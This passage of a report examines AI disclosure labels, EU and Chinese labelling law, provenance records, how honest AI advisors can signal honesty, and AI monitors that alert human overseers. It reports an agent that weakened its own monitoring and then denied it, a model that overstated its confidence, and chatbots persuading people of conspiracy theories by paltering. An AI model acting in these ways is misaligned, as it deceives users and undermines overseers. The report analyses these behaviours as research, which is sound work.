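| 10% | 0.05 | 0.26 |
| 25% | 0.13 | 0.64 |
| 50% | 0.26 | 1.28 |
| 100% | 0.51 | 2.55 |
| *Cost of disclosing, for comparison* | *0.19* | *0.23* |

If trust matters no more than the credibility of one post, concealing AI use does less damage on average than disclosing it as long as the chance of discovery is below 37%. That threshold falls to 9% if trust matters five times as much.

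The choice is harder for an agency that posts often. If each post has an independent 1% risk of discovery, the chance of at least one discovery in 100 posts is 63%. But concealment also avoids a loss of 0.18 points of credibility on each post, or 18 points over the 100 posts. Disclosure therefore loses less credibility overall only if a discovery would damage trust in many later messages. Long and colleagues measured trust only minutes after the revelation, so their study can't show whether the damage would last that long.

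These sums probably understate the harm from concealment, because participants rated the posts before learning about the AI. In Long's news experiment, learning about the AI lowered opinions of the content as well as the source. But the estimate for early disclosure is uncertain, and disclosing early could have reduced trust by up to about 0.17 points.

A false denial would gain the agency almost nothing. Posts with a badge denying any use of AI were 0.07 points more credible than posts that didn't mention AI, a difference that could be due to chance. For the same reason, an agency that doesn't use AI has little to gain from saying so.

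### What the law requires

Senders in the European Union no longer have a legal choice in some of these decisions. The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains the duties, which began to apply on 2 August 2026. The table leaves out a separate rule on systems that recognise emotions or sort people by biometric data.

| Who | Duty | Main exception |
|---|---|---|
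| Providers of chatbots and similar systems | Make sure people know from the start that they are dealing with AI | When this is obvious |
| Providers of systems that generate content | Put machine-readable marks in the output | Standard editing, such as correcting grammar |
| Professional users | Visibly or audibly label deepfakes | A lighter duty for evident art, satire and fiction |
| Professional users | Label text that informs the public on matters of public interest | Text under human review or editorial control |

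Providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the marks, so all four duties now apply in full. Fines can reach 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. People who use AI privately do not have to label anything.

The exception for text matters most to a health agency, since public health counts as a matter of public interest. Under the Act's wording, reproduced in ai-act-law.eu's *Transparency obligations for providers and deployers of certain AI systems*, the exception applies if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Commission adds that the reviewer must know the subject and examine the substance, not just check the spelling. If the agency's food safety expert does this and the agency takes legal responsibility, it can publish the AI-drafted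 post about chicken without a label, but it still faces the dilemma of whether to disclose voluntarily.

Pictures have no such exception. Under the European Commission's (2026) guidelines, a realistic image counts as a deepfake even if its subject is invented, provided that the subject could exist and viewers would wrongly take the image for authentic. An AI-made "photograph" of an imaginary cook rinsing a chicken would probably need a label, even if the expert had checked it carefully. Readers who see the label may assume that AI also wrote the text, as one participant did in the British experiment on news photographs.

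The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* offers an optional EU icon in three variants. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the law.

China's labelling rules, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, took effect on 1 September that year. Providers must put visible labels on many kinds of AI-generated text, images, sound and video, and hidden marks in the files' metadata. Platforms look for these marks and tell users that content is AI-generated if they find a hidden mark, that it may be AI-generated if only the uploader declares it, and that it is suspected to be AI-generated if they find only other traces. These wordings reflect how sure the platform is that AI made the content, but readers could easily mistake them for ratings of its accuracy.

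### "Generated", "assisted" or "could mislead"

*Labeling AI-generated media online* (Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues, 2025) compared labels about how content was made with labels about its potential to mislead. In two experiments, 7,579 Americans saw social media posts with AI-made images that journalists or fact-checkers had found misleading. After an unrelated task, they rated how much they believed each post's main claim. The table shows results from the second experiment. The effects of the three single labels are calculated from the published averages and interactions.

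| Label | Change in belief (standard deviations) |
|---|---|
| Generated using AI | −0.23 |
| Edited or digitally altered | −0.17 |
| Could mislead people | −0.21 |
| Generated using AI, and could mislead | −0.34 |
| Edited or altered, and could mislead | −0.28 |

A label that simply said AI had made the image reduced belief about as much as a warning that the image could mislead. In the first experiment, the AI label had a weaker effect (−0.14) than a label calling the image manipulated (−0.27). The AI label had no clear effect on whether people said they would share the post.

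Every image in these experiments was misleading, so participants were better off believing them less. The results don't show how the labels would affect belief in an accurate AI-made diagram. But if people treat "generated using AI" as a hint of deception, they will believe the diagram less too, as happened with true headlines.

For text, a milder label probably reduces the penalty in some settings without removing it. *Are all uses of AI created equal?* (2026), the journal study that Florida State University described, found that both "AI-assisted" and "AI-influenced" did better than "AI-generated". How much readers knew about AI mattered less than the researchers had expected. Because this comparison ranks the labels against one another, it doesn't show that "AI-assisted" has no penalty. The CDC's posts did no better with "edited by AI" than with "generated by AI", and Schilke and Reimann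 found a penalty even for proofreading.

A label can also change what people think of an AI without changing how much it influences them. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) tested notices on a sycophantic AI system, one that flatters users and agrees with them too readily. Among 2,610 participants, a basic AI notice had no significant effect on opinions of the system. Notices that described its sycophancy lowered trust in it by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations but did not reduce its influence. Notices about an AI's intent to persuade did reduce its influence on political views, so a more explicit warning can change belief but does not always do so.

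### Explaining more, and listing sources

Readers tend to want more than a label. More than 80% of Toff and Simon's participants thought news organisations should disclose their use of AI, and 78% of those wanted a note explaining how it was used. *Uneven Use, Similar Trust Generative AI in Denmark and Romania* (2026) cites focus groups that wanted something similar.

Toff and Simon had 1,483 Americans read one of three AI-written articles, on the film *Barbie*, an international summit or a criminal investigation of the US president's son. The articles were attributed to an invented outlet, "Intelligent Press". An AI label lowered trust in the outlet from 5.9 to 5.5 out of 10, but hardly changed how accurate people thought the article was (2.03 with the label and 2.06 without it, on a four-point scale). Trust in the outlet fell most among people who already trusted the news, and did not fall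 among those who didn't trust the news at all.

Some participants also saw a list of links to the reports the AI had used. The label reduced trust little or not at all when this list was present. The list made little difference when there was no label, so it seems to ease a doubt that the label creates. It may have reassured people who never opened a link. If so, a careless or dishonest publisher could get the same benefit by listing irrelevant sources.

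Longer explanations have had mixed results. *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod and Cools, 2026), an experiment with 40 people, found that a detailed account of AI use lowered trust in news, while a single line did not. Both made readers check the sources more often, especially the detailed account. In advertising, *More Than Saying "It's AI"* (Le, Khan and colleagues, 2026) found that people thought better of an advertisement when it explained AI's role clearly, particularly if it also signalled compliance with regulation. The study compared clear disclosures with vague ones, though, so people may still think better of an advertisement that doesn't mention AI.

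One possible reason for the conflict is that an explanation can reveal more or less AI use than readers had assumed. People who see a label with no explanation tend to assume that AI did everything, and in the headline experiment, defining the label to mean a smaller role for AI removed the penalty. But a reader who had assumed that AI only checked the spelling may be put off by a full list of what it did.

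### What provenance records prove

Anyone can leave off an AI label or write a false one. Participants in *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (2026), a study of how authors disclose AI use, often described disclosure as an "honour" system because nobody checks it. Schilke and Reimann suggest, in an article republished by the University of Arizona, that the threat of exposure can make people follow a mandatory disclosure policy if an organisation enforces it strictly, such as by using AI detectors.

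Provenance records offer a different kind of check, for example on a photograph the agency takes of a laboratory test that shows water splashing off a chicken. Adobe, Microsoft and other companies developed the best-known standard, Content Credentials, and Long and colleagues modelled their badges on it.

1. The camera calculates a hash, a short code that will no longer match if anyone alters the file. It stores the hash in a record with details such as the time and the device, and signs the record with a secret key.
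2. When somebody crops the picture, the editing program adds a new record that lists the change, refers to the earlier record and contains a new hash. The program signs this record too.
3. When the agency publishes the picture, it signs with its own key. A certificate from a recognised issuer links that key to the agency's name.
4. A reader's browser or app recalculates the hash and compares it with the one in the record. It also uses a public key to check the signature, and looks up the certificate's issuer on a list of trusted ones.

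If all the checks succeed, the reader knows which key signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. The picture's message could still be false, because the agency could sign a false claim, and a camera can properly sign a photograph of a staged scene or of a screen showing a fake. An entry stating that nobody used AI is only as reliable as the software or person that made it.

Records also get lost or go wrong. Many platforms strip them from uploaded files, and screenshots and copied text don't carry them. Most genuine pictures have never had one, so a missing record is poor evidence of fakery. A record can be wrong if someone steals the signing key or the device has a fault. In September 2025 Nikon withdrew the certificates for one of its cameras after a photographer got it to sign a picture it hadn't taken.

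A valid record can rule out impostors. In the earlier likelihood-ratio example, where dishonest senders assert a claim whether or not it is true, a reader who thinks half of the possible senders are honest should raise belief from 0.30 to 0.44. If a signature convinces that reader that the post came from an agency with a 90% chance of being honest, belief should rise to 0.74. If the reader gives the agency only a 30% chance, belief should rise only to 0.37. The post still moves belief towards the truth, but less than it would have without the signature.

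The machine-readable marks in EU law don't provide this benefit. According to the European Commission's guidelines, the marks concern how content was made, not who made it, and providers should not process information about the creator for this purpose. A mark can therefore show that AI made the agency's picture, but not that it came from the agency.

### Adding a notice about verification

In *Visible sources and invisible risks*, Lin and Zhang report that an AI notice made false posts more credible in their Weibo experiment. They propose pairing such a label with a notice about verification, but they did not test the combination. Wittenberg and colleagues came closest to testing it with their combined labels, but they used only misleading images. Toff and Simon's list of sources let readers verify an article but did not tell them that anyone had. In the experiments on medical advice, a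 doctor's review did not improve ratings, but it appeared only on sound advice.

A notice that reads "not independently verified" would carry very little information if checkers can examine only a small share of posts. Suppose they examine one post in ten, approving 90% of the true ones and 10% of the false ones. The notice would then appear on 91% of true posts and 99% of false ones. A reader who thought a post 50% likely to be true should lower that to 48%. Many readers would presumably take the notice as a much stronger warning and doubt many true posts that nobody had checked.

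Marking posts that a checker has approved would be far more useful. In the same example, if half of all posts are true, an approved post is 90% likely to be true. A platform would do better to mark approved posts, name the checker, and distinguish "not yet checked" from "checked and found false". This approach is also untested.

### Whether a label that lowers belief is fair

There is an ethical case for disclosing AI use even when disclosure makes a true message less effective. Readers may care whether a person thought about their problem, as well as whether the message is accurate. They may also have good reasons to discount what a machine writes, and concealing AI use keeps them from deciding whether to do so. Toff and Simon add that openness is part of how journalists show their commitment to the truth, and that AI systems can shape reporters' work in ways that are hard to see. Concealment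 also harms honest senders, because each case that comes to light gives readers a reason to suspect their unlabelled messages.

However, labels can be unfair to both senders and readers. Developers on the games store Steam complain that its AI label brings bad reviews no matter how little AI they used, according to *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026). Steam has since narrowed the rule to AI-generated content that ships with the game, which excludes development tools. Tim Sweeney, the head of the games company Epic, argues that such labels make no sense because nearly all future production will involve AI. People learn nothing from a label that appears on everything, which is a reason to use labels that distinguish light use from heavy use.

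A more serious objection is that a label can be true and still mislead. If a journalist writes an article and AI tidies the prose, a reader who sees "AI-generated" may conclude that no human was involved and that the facts are less reliable than they are. A publisher or regulator that knows this and still insists on the label alone is responsible for the mistake, much as an advertiser is responsible for a misleading statistic. Disclosing nothing would leave readers with the opposite mistake of thinking AI played no part. A softer term such as "AI-assisted" would also mislead if AI wrote the whole text.

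Designers can check whether a label is fair by asking readers what they think AI did, whether anyone checked the result, and how likely it is to be wrong. A fair label makes the first two answers more accurate and changes the third only as much as real error rates justify. The health agency might try "AI drafted this post, and our food safety team checked it and is responsible for it", if that is true. It should first test the wording on a random share of its readers, because in Prajod and Cools's experiment the fuller explanation was the one that lowered trust.

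## How an honest AI advisor can show that it is honest

Even a well-worded label shows only what an AI did, so readers still have to judge whether the AI is trying to mislead them. Suppose a pharmacy offers a chatbot that advises customers whether they need a medicine. The pharmacy earns money when the answer is yes, so customers have reason to be wary even if the chatbot is honest. To earn their trust, an honest chatbot needs a signal that a manipulative one could not send, or would lose too much by sending.

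### The test for a signal of honesty

The likelihood ratio applies to trust in an advisor as well as to belief in a claim. A signal is evidence of a chatbot's honesty to the extent that an honest chatbot is more likely to send it than a manipulative one is.

Spending money does not by itself show that an advisor is honest. In *On Cheap Talk and Burned Money*, Kartik separates costs that are the same for every sender from costs that differ between them. An advertising campaign costs an honest pharmacy and a manipulative one the same, and the manipulative one may gain more from it. A promise to compensate customers for bad advice costs the manipulative pharmacy more, because its advice is wrong more often. Suppose a customer's trust is worth £10 to the pharmacy, and that an honest chatbot is wrong 5% of the time and a manipulative one 50%. Compensation of £50 would cost the honest pharmacy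 £2.50 per customer on average and the manipulative one £25, so only the honest one would gain by making the promise. Any sum between £20 and £200 would work, provided customers can tell when the advice was wrong.

| Signal | Could a manipulative advisor send it? |
|---|---|
| "I am honest" | Yes, at no cost |
| A warm tone | Yes, at almost no cost |
| Admitted uncertainty | Yes, though it may lose business at the time |
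| Advice against the provider's interest | Yes, on small matters, to win trust for large ones |
| Checkable evidence | Yes, by showing only the facts that suit it |
| A scored track record | Only by being accurate on the scored questions |
| Published instructions | Yes, unless outsiders can confirm that the system follows them |
| Outside audits | Only by deceiving the auditor or picking a lenient one |

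### Signals within the conversation

A warm, human tone can mislead people about who is writing and whether the writer is honest. *Discerning Authorship in Online Health Communities* (2026) found that human-sounding cues in AI-written advice about diabetes made participants worse at telling who had written it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had people talk to a chatbot that argued either for or against a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. People rated the two chatbots about equally unbiased, but they found the one that promoted the theory more collaborative and its arguments stronger, and their trust in AI rose more after talking to it. One likely reason is that participants had chosen theories they half believed, so the chatbot that argued against the theory was also challenging their judgement.

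Admitting uncertainty is a better signal, but an advisor can do it strategically. In *The Confidence Game*, Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti (2026) model an AI agent that earns a fee whenever a user hands it a task, even if it fails. The agent knows its chance of success and reports high or low confidence. If users took every report as honest, they would attribute a failure after a confident report to bad luck. Some agents could then earn more fees by exaggerating, so honest reporting is not an equilibrium.

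The researchers put a language model in the agent's place and told it how likely it was to succeed at each task. It still claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it would probably fail. Suppose half of all agents are honest, the other half behave like this model on hard tasks, and all agents report high confidence on easy tasks. An honest agent is then about 2.3 times as likely as the others to admit doubt on a hard task (1/0.44), so an admission of doubt should raise a user's trust from 50% to 69%. But a strategic agent may know this and admit doubt to win more business later. Admitting doubt also lets it hide a likely failure, because a user who does the task herself never sees how the agent would have done.

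A pharmacy chatbot that tells a customer not to buy a medicine gives up a sale, which is good evidence of honesty if the sale was worth much. But manipulators can also build a reputation for honesty. *Political Correctness* (Morris, 2001) describes earlier models in which a bad advisor sometimes tells the truth to gain trust and then exploits it. A pharmacy's chatbot could advise customers against a £5 cough syrup so that they trust it when it recommends a £300 course of supplements.

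### Why unverifiable advice loses detail

When customers can't check advice, an advisor whose interests differ even slightly from theirs can't credibly give them exact figures. In *Strategic Information Transmission*, Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out how much information the advisor can still convey.

Suppose only the chatbot has access to the right length of a treatment, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the pharmacy wants each customer's treatment to be 0.12 longer. If customers followed the chatbot's recommendation exactly, the chatbot would add 0.12 to the right length. Customers who expected this would subtract 0.12, and the chatbot would then have to add more to get the length the pharmacy wants.

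A customer can believe a rough statement, because exaggerating it would overshoot the length the pharmacy wants. Suppose the chatbot says only "short", for anything below 0.26, or "long", for anything above. A customer who hears "short" chooses the middle of that range, 0.13, and one who hears "long" chooses 0.63. If the right length is 0.20, the pharmacy would like the customer to choose 0.32. That is closer to 0.13 than to 0.63, so the chatbot serves the pharmacy best by saying "short", which is true.

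Customers can believe fewer ranges as the chatbot's interests diverge from theirs. The chatbot can use seven ranges when its bias is 0.01, four at 0.04, three at 0.08 and two at 0.12. When the bias is 0.25 or more, its advice carries no information.

Language models do not behave this way unless someone prompts them to. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) gave eight models the true value, a bias and the payoff rule, and had each send a message. The models mostly stated the true value plus their bias, so with a bias of 0.12 and a true value of 0.30, the typical message would be 0.42. On a scale where 1 means full revelation, their messages at that bias scored 0.82, excluding one model that often broke the format rules, while the theory allows at most 0.18. Telling the models to maximise their own payoff made almost no difference. But when the researchers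 told them how many ranges the theory predicts, the newer reasoning models often worked out the correct ranges.

Customers will take too much medicine unless they know how much the provider is exaggerating and correct for it. This is a practical reason for the provider to disclose what it gains from its advice, though a customer who knows the size of a commission may still not know how much the provider exaggerates.

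### Why silence about checkable facts looks bad

An advisor that can prove what it says is in a stronger position. Suppose the pharmacy has a trial result for every remedy, from one star to five, which it can show or withhold but not falsify. It will show a five-star result. Customers who see no result then know that the remedy has four stars at most, so the pharmacy will also show four-star results to keep those remedies from looking worse than they are. The same reasoning applies to three stars and then two, until the pharmacy withholds only one-star results. Economists call this unravelling, and CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Silence is Safest* (2018) traces it to a 1981 article by Paul Milgrom. Sanford Grossman published a version in the same year.

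The argument holds only if showing a result costs nothing and customers know the pharmacy has one. It is weaker when the pharmacy can't tell what customers want, since a remedy that causes drowsiness may suit one person and put off another. Customers also have to draw the right conclusion from silence, which people often don't. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports an experiment with a simple version of this game, in which senders showed good results and withheld bad ones. Many receivers were not suspicious enough of the missing results unless they got repeated feedback.

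Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* places claims that can be freely invented and facts that can't be faked at two ends of a continuum. A chatbot's advice usually falls between them. A customer can look up each study it cites but can't tell which studies it left out, and won't be suspicious of omissions they don't notice. The pharmacy could make omissions visible by having the chatbot complete the same short form for every recommendation. The form could ask for the benefit per thousand patients, the most common harm, the cheapest alternative, and what the pharmacy earns. A blank line would then arouse suspicion, as a missing trial result does.

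### When telling the truth makes an advisor look biased

Morris shows that an honest advisor can have a reason to lie because it wants to be believed later. In his model, the advisor knows something about whether the true state is 0 or 1. A good advisor wants exactly what the decision maker wants, while a bad one always pushes towards 1.

Let 1 mean that a customer needs the medicine and 0 that they don't, and suppose the two are equally likely. Customers think that 60% of such chatbots are honest and that the biased ones always say "1". Honest chatbots say "1" half the time, so after hearing it a customer should put the chance that the chatbot is honest at

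(0.6 × 0.5) / (0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1) = 0.30 / 0.70 ≈ 0.43

If an honest chatbot judges correctly 75% of the time, trust in it falls from 0.60 to 0.43 even though the answer was true, and being right does not fully restore that trust.

| Answer | What the customer learns later | Chance that the chatbot is honest |
|---|---|---|
| "0" | Either result | 1.00 |
| "1" | Nothing yet | 0.43 |
| "1" | The answer was right | 0.53 |
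| "1" | The answer was wrong | 0.27 |

The customer's belief that they need the medicine still moves towards the truth, rising from 0.50 to 0.61. It would rise to 0.75 if every chatbot were honest, so the customer discounts the advice, but it doesn't backfire. The lost trust also weakens later advice. If the same customer asks about another medicine before finding out whether the first answer was right, a second "1" would raise their belief that they need that medicine only to 0.57.

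An honest chatbot that expects to give more important advice later therefore has a reason to say "0" now, even to a customer who needs the medicine and will go without treatment as a result. If honest chatbots did this routinely, customers could no longer learn much from "0" about whether they needed the medicine, so the lie would defeat its purpose. Morris proves that when later decisions matter enough compared with the current one, the advisor's first answer conveys no information.

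When customers pay attention to an advisor's reputation, a biased advisor may also give less slanted advice to protect its name, and customers gradually learn which advisors to trust. These benefits outweigh the harm from the honest advisor's temptation to lie in some cases but not in others.

The result depends on customers knowing which way a biased advisor would lean. If equal numbers of biased chatbots pushed for and against medicines, neither answer would look worse. The problem also disappears if the advisor can later prove what it knew when it gave the advice, provided it cares enough about its reputation. A chatbot could do this by saving the test results it relied on. The problem shrinks if the advisor values telling the truth for its own sake, even when nobody believes it. This suggests that developers should reward honesty directly, because a chatbot trained to maximise customers'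 trust ratings might tell them too often that they need nothing.

### Why some suspicion is deserved

People have some reason to discount an AI's arguments, because making a chatbot more persuasive can also make it less accurate. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 76,977 British adults discuss political issues with one of 19 language models, and checked 466,769 of the models' claims. The most persuasive of the eight instructions they gave the models was to provide plenty of facts and evidence. It shifted opinions by 10.6 points out of 100, compared with 8.3 points when the model was just told to be as persuasive as possible.

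With that instruction, the March 2025 version of GPT-4o made more than 25 checkable claims per conversation, and 62% of them were accurate. With other instructions, it made fewer than 10, and 78% were accurate. A person could therefore receive about nine inaccurate claims in a conversation, rather than about two. In the settings designed to be most persuasive, 29.7% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average.

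The inaccuracy seems to result from making so many claims, and doesn't seem to be why the claims persuade. When the researchers told one model to make up information, it became less accurate but no more persuasive. Training a model to imitate earlier successful conversations improved its accuracy without changing how persuasive it was. An honest advisor may therefore lose little persuasiveness by leaving out doubtful claims. Newer models are still highly persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) found that seven of them changed political attitudes more than standard campaign advertisements did.

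Costello and colleagues tested more directly whether chatbots favour the truth. AI can talk people out of conspiracy theories, but they found that it could also talk people into one. They ran three experiments with 2,724 Americans. The first used a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards, the second used the standard version, and the third used the standard version with an instruction to use only accurate and truthful arguments.

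| Version of the chatbot | Change in belief when arguing for the theory | Change in belief when arguing against it |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | +13.7 | −12.1 |
| Standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| Told to use only accurate arguments | +4.8 | −11.2 |

OpenAI's safeguards made little difference, but the accuracy instruction made the chatbot less than half as persuasive when promoting conspiracy theories. Part of the drop came from the roughly 15% of conversations in which the chatbot refused or ended up arguing against the theory. But it was also less persuasive when it did argue for the theory. The instruction had no clear effect on how well it debunked conspiracy theories.

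The chatbot seems to have produced the remaining 4.8 points by paltering, which means misleading people with true statements, for example by stressing suggestive facts and leaving out their context. Its claims in these conversations scored 90 out of 100 for accuracy, almost the same as the 91 for debunking. One way to catch paltering is to check whether listeners would still reach the same conclusion after hearing what the advisor left out.

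### Disclosing what an AI is for

Customers who can't see every omission can still ask what the system's goal is. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested this in a market for credence goods, services such as car repairs where buyers can't judge what they need. Each consumer was equally likely to have a big or a small problem and saw the prices of four experts. Consumers who chose an expert had to accept whatever treatment that expert gave. With no rules against fraud, the expert could give a consumer with a big problem the cheap treatment, which wouldn't fix it, and charge the full price.

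Human experts could hand their pricing and treatment decisions to the AI model Claude 3.5 Sonnet. In one version, the AI always had to maximise the expert's earnings. In the other, the expert could choose the AI's objective, and the main options were the expert's own earnings, the total earnings of both sides, and an equal outcome for both. Consumers always knew which experts used AI, but only some saw the AI's objective. The table shows the market with no rules against fraud. Efficiency is the group's income as a share of the most it could have earned.

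| AI's objective | Shown to consumers? | Consumers who chose an expert | Efficiency | Average consumer earnings | Average expert earnings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by the expert | Yes | 80% | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Chosen by the expert | No | 66% | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the expert's earnings | Yes | 56% | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the expert's earnings | No | 70% | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

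Disclosing the AI's objective attracted consumers when experts could choose a considerate one, but drove them away when the AI was always selfish. When experts had a choice, disclosure cut the share of consumers who went to a selfish AI from 53% to 11% and raised the share who went to an AI that maximised total earnings from 20% to 58%. Disclosing an objective can therefore help people tell good advisors from bad ones, which a label that says only "AI" can't do.

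Experts earned the most, though, when a selfish AI's objective stayed hidden, so they can't be relied on to disclose it voluntarily. Disclosure worked because the researchers supplied the information, which gave consumers no reason to doubt it. A real pharmacy could falsely claim that its selfish AI had a generous objective.

The wording of an objective can also mislead. In a simulated market where the law required experts to solve every problem, an AI told to maximise total earnings still overcharged in 92% of cases, because overcharging moves money from customers to experts without changing the total. The legal rule made disclosure less important, since it raised efficiency in the markets with human consumers whether or not they could see the objective. Like the pharmacy's promise of compensation, the rule makes bad advice expensive for the provider, so customers depend less on knowing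 the provider's motives.

### Records, instructions and audits

A good scored track record is hard to fake because even a manipulator can earn one only by being accurate. Suppose the chatbot gives the chance that a remedy will clear a cough within a week, and its penalty is the squared difference between that chance and the result, which is 1 if the cough clears and 0 if it doesn't. If the chatbot believes the chance is 70% and says so, it expects an average penalty of 0.21. If it says 95% to make a sale, the expected penalty rises to 0.27. Economists call this a proper scoring rule because the chatbot minimizes its expected penalty by reporting what it believes.

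The rule only works if the penalty matters more to the pharmacy than the sale. The chatbot's record can also be incomplete, because customers who ignore its advice never learn whether the remedy would have worked. A manipulative chatbot could give accurate advice about coughs, where its results are public, and still mislead people about supplements, where nobody tracks the results. A record should therefore cover the kind of advice the customer wants and the version of the chatbot giving it.

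Published instructions give outsiders something to check. *Constitutional adapters* (2026) quotes principles under which Anthropic's model Claude should influence people only through legitimate means, such as evidence, demonstrations and sound arguments. According to the principles, Claude talks to so many people that even a lie that seems justified in one conversation could widely damage trust in it. A manipulative company could publish the same text, so the text alone does not show that an AI advisor is honest.

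A binding instruction to be accurate could signal honesty because it would hinder a dishonest advisor much more than an honest one. In the conspiracy experiments, such an instruction made the chatbot much less persuasive when it promoted a falsehood, but only slightly less persuasive when it argued for the truth. However, customers lack a way to know that the instruction is in force and that the model obeys it.

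An auditor with access to the system could test the pharmacy's chatbot for bias by describing the same patient to it twice, once with medicine A as the more profitable product and once with medicine B. If the chatbot recommends whichever medicine is more profitable, it is biased, even if every sentence it wrote was true. The auditor needs to test the version that customers use, publish bad results as well as good ones, and not depend on the pharmacy for future work.

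Software errors can also make an audit wrong. Hasani Balyani and colleagues found that their scoring software had misread one model's messages. The model had stated all seven correct ranges in 80% of its messages, but the software reported that it had used only two. An audit should also measure whether users believe the system when it is right. *Verification Required* (2026), a test of AI persuasion, scores senders for omission and exaggeration, and receivers for "paranoia", or mistaken suspicion of true claims.

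### When the best true argument looks like manipulation

Suppose a customer with an irregular heartbeat tells a pharmacy's chatbot that they have stopped taking their blood thinner because they feel fine. The best true argument the chatbot can give is that stopping can lead to a stroke, so they should speak to a doctor today about restarting. It is frightening, urges quick action and could earn the pharmacy money, so it looks like high-pressure selling.

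The chatbot should not drop the argument or soften its conclusion to seem neutral, because that is the mistake Morris describes. He considers it harmless for speakers to change their words to avoid a bad impression when listeners still understand what they mean. The chatbot can likewise change its wording as long as the customer still learns how serious the risk is. It can also mention the risk of a stroke even though this may frighten the customer, because the risk is real and relevant, and Claude's published principles allow appeals to emotion that are accurate and relevant.

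The chatbot can also remove some reasons for suspicion. It could say that the pharmacy earns money from the prescription and that the customer can collect the medicine elsewhere. It could give the yearly risk of a stroke with and without the medicine, as well as the risk of bleeding, the main argument against taking it. Mentioning bleeding may make the message less persuasive, but a customer who later discovered that the chatbot had hidden this risk would have good reason to distrust the rest of its advice.

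If the customer still thinks the chatbot is selling something, more arguments from the chatbot will probably achieve little. A doctor who earns nothing from the prescription is more credible, and the chatbot should give the customer a way to reach one. Sending customers to an independent source also signals honesty, because a manipulative chatbot would risk exposure by doing so. The signal is strong only if enough customers consult the source, because a manipulator can safely invite people to check its advice if it expects that nobody will.

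## When AI systems warn human overseers

People who supervise AI systems may have to rely on another AI, whereas a customer who distrusts a pharmacy's chatbot can ask a doctor. Suppose a software company lets AI agents edit its programs. A second AI, the monitor, reads a log of each edit and flags any that look dangerous, and an engineer decides whether to step in. The engineer faces a similar choice when an agent reports a danger or its own mistake. The damage goes ahead if the engineer ignores a true alarm, and nobody looks for the fault if the engineer accepts a false reassurance.

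### Why most of a good monitor's alarms can be false

Suppose the monitor flags 99% of faulty edits and wrongly flags 1% of sound ones, and one edit in 1,000 is faulty. Out of 100,000 edits, 100 are faulty, and the monitor flags 99 of them. It also flags 999 of the 99,900 sound edits. So only 99 of its 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are correct.

The figure is low because faults are rare. The same monitor would look excellent in a company with careless agents.

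| Share of edits that are faulty | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 92% |
| 1 in 100 | 50% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 9% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% |

An engineer can reasonably give each of the monitor's alarms a 9% chance of being right. The alarm has still raised the chance of a fault from 0.1% to 9%, which can be enough to justify acting. If an investigation costs £100 and an undetected fault costs £50,000, ignoring an alarm costs about £4,500 on average. Investigating is worthwhile as long as a fault would cost more than about £1,100.

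A second check can make alarms much more reliable. If another monitor is equally accurate and makes unrelated mistakes, 91% of the edits that both flag are faulty, and they both flag 98% of all faulty edits. But if the second monitor also flags half of the sound edits that the first one wrongly flagged, only 16% of the edits that both flag are faulty. Two copies of one model reading the same log would probably share many mistakes, so their agreement would add little evidence that an edit is faulty.

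### When the monitor might be deceiving

The engineer has so far doubted only the monitor's accuracy, but could also reasonably doubt its honesty. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its agents had weakened the monitoring of its work and then falsely denied doing so (ABC News, *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring*, 2026).

Suppose the engineer thinks there is a 10% chance that the monitor stays silent about every faulty edit, while treating sound edits as before.

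| | If the monitor is honest | With a 10% chance that it hides faults |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a fault after an alarm | 9.0% | 8.2% |
| Chance of a fault after silence | 1 in 99,000 | 1 in 9,100 |

This suspicion barely changes how strongly an alarm indicates a fault, but it raises the estimated probability of a fault about 11-fold when the monitor is silent. The engineer should therefore keep investigating alarms and also consider checking unflagged edits. If a fault would cost £5 million, the average loss per unflagged edit is about £50 with an honest monitor and £550 with the suspect one. At £100 per check, checking unflagged edits is worthwhile only with the suspect monitor.

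A true alarm would backfire only if the engineer were much more suspicious of the monitor. They would have to think there was about a 50% chance that it flags every sound edit and no faulty ones.

An agent's report of its own mistake often combines a warning with a reassurance. If it reports that it deleted the wrong file and has since restored it, the admission is fairly credible because it goes against the agent's interest, like a seller's advice not to buy. The engineer should check that the file was restored.

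### What false alarms do to people

Hospital monitors have an accuracy problem much like the one in the example. For *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (2014), Drew, Harris and colleagues recorded every alarm in five intensive care units for 31 days. Monitors for the 461 patients produced more than 2.5 million alarms, including 187 audible ones per bed per day. Specialists checked 12,671 alarms that signaled an abnormal heart rhythm and found that 88.8% were false. The paper also describes a patient who died in 2010 after several low heart rate alarms that no one on the unit recalled hearing.

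Designers accept many false alarms because they want to miss as few emergencies as possible. *Effects of Trust, Self-Confidence, and Feedback on the Use of Decision Automation* describes how this "fail-safe approach" leads them to set alarm thresholds very low. After repeated false alarms, people respond more slowly or less often, which psychologists call the cry-wolf effect.

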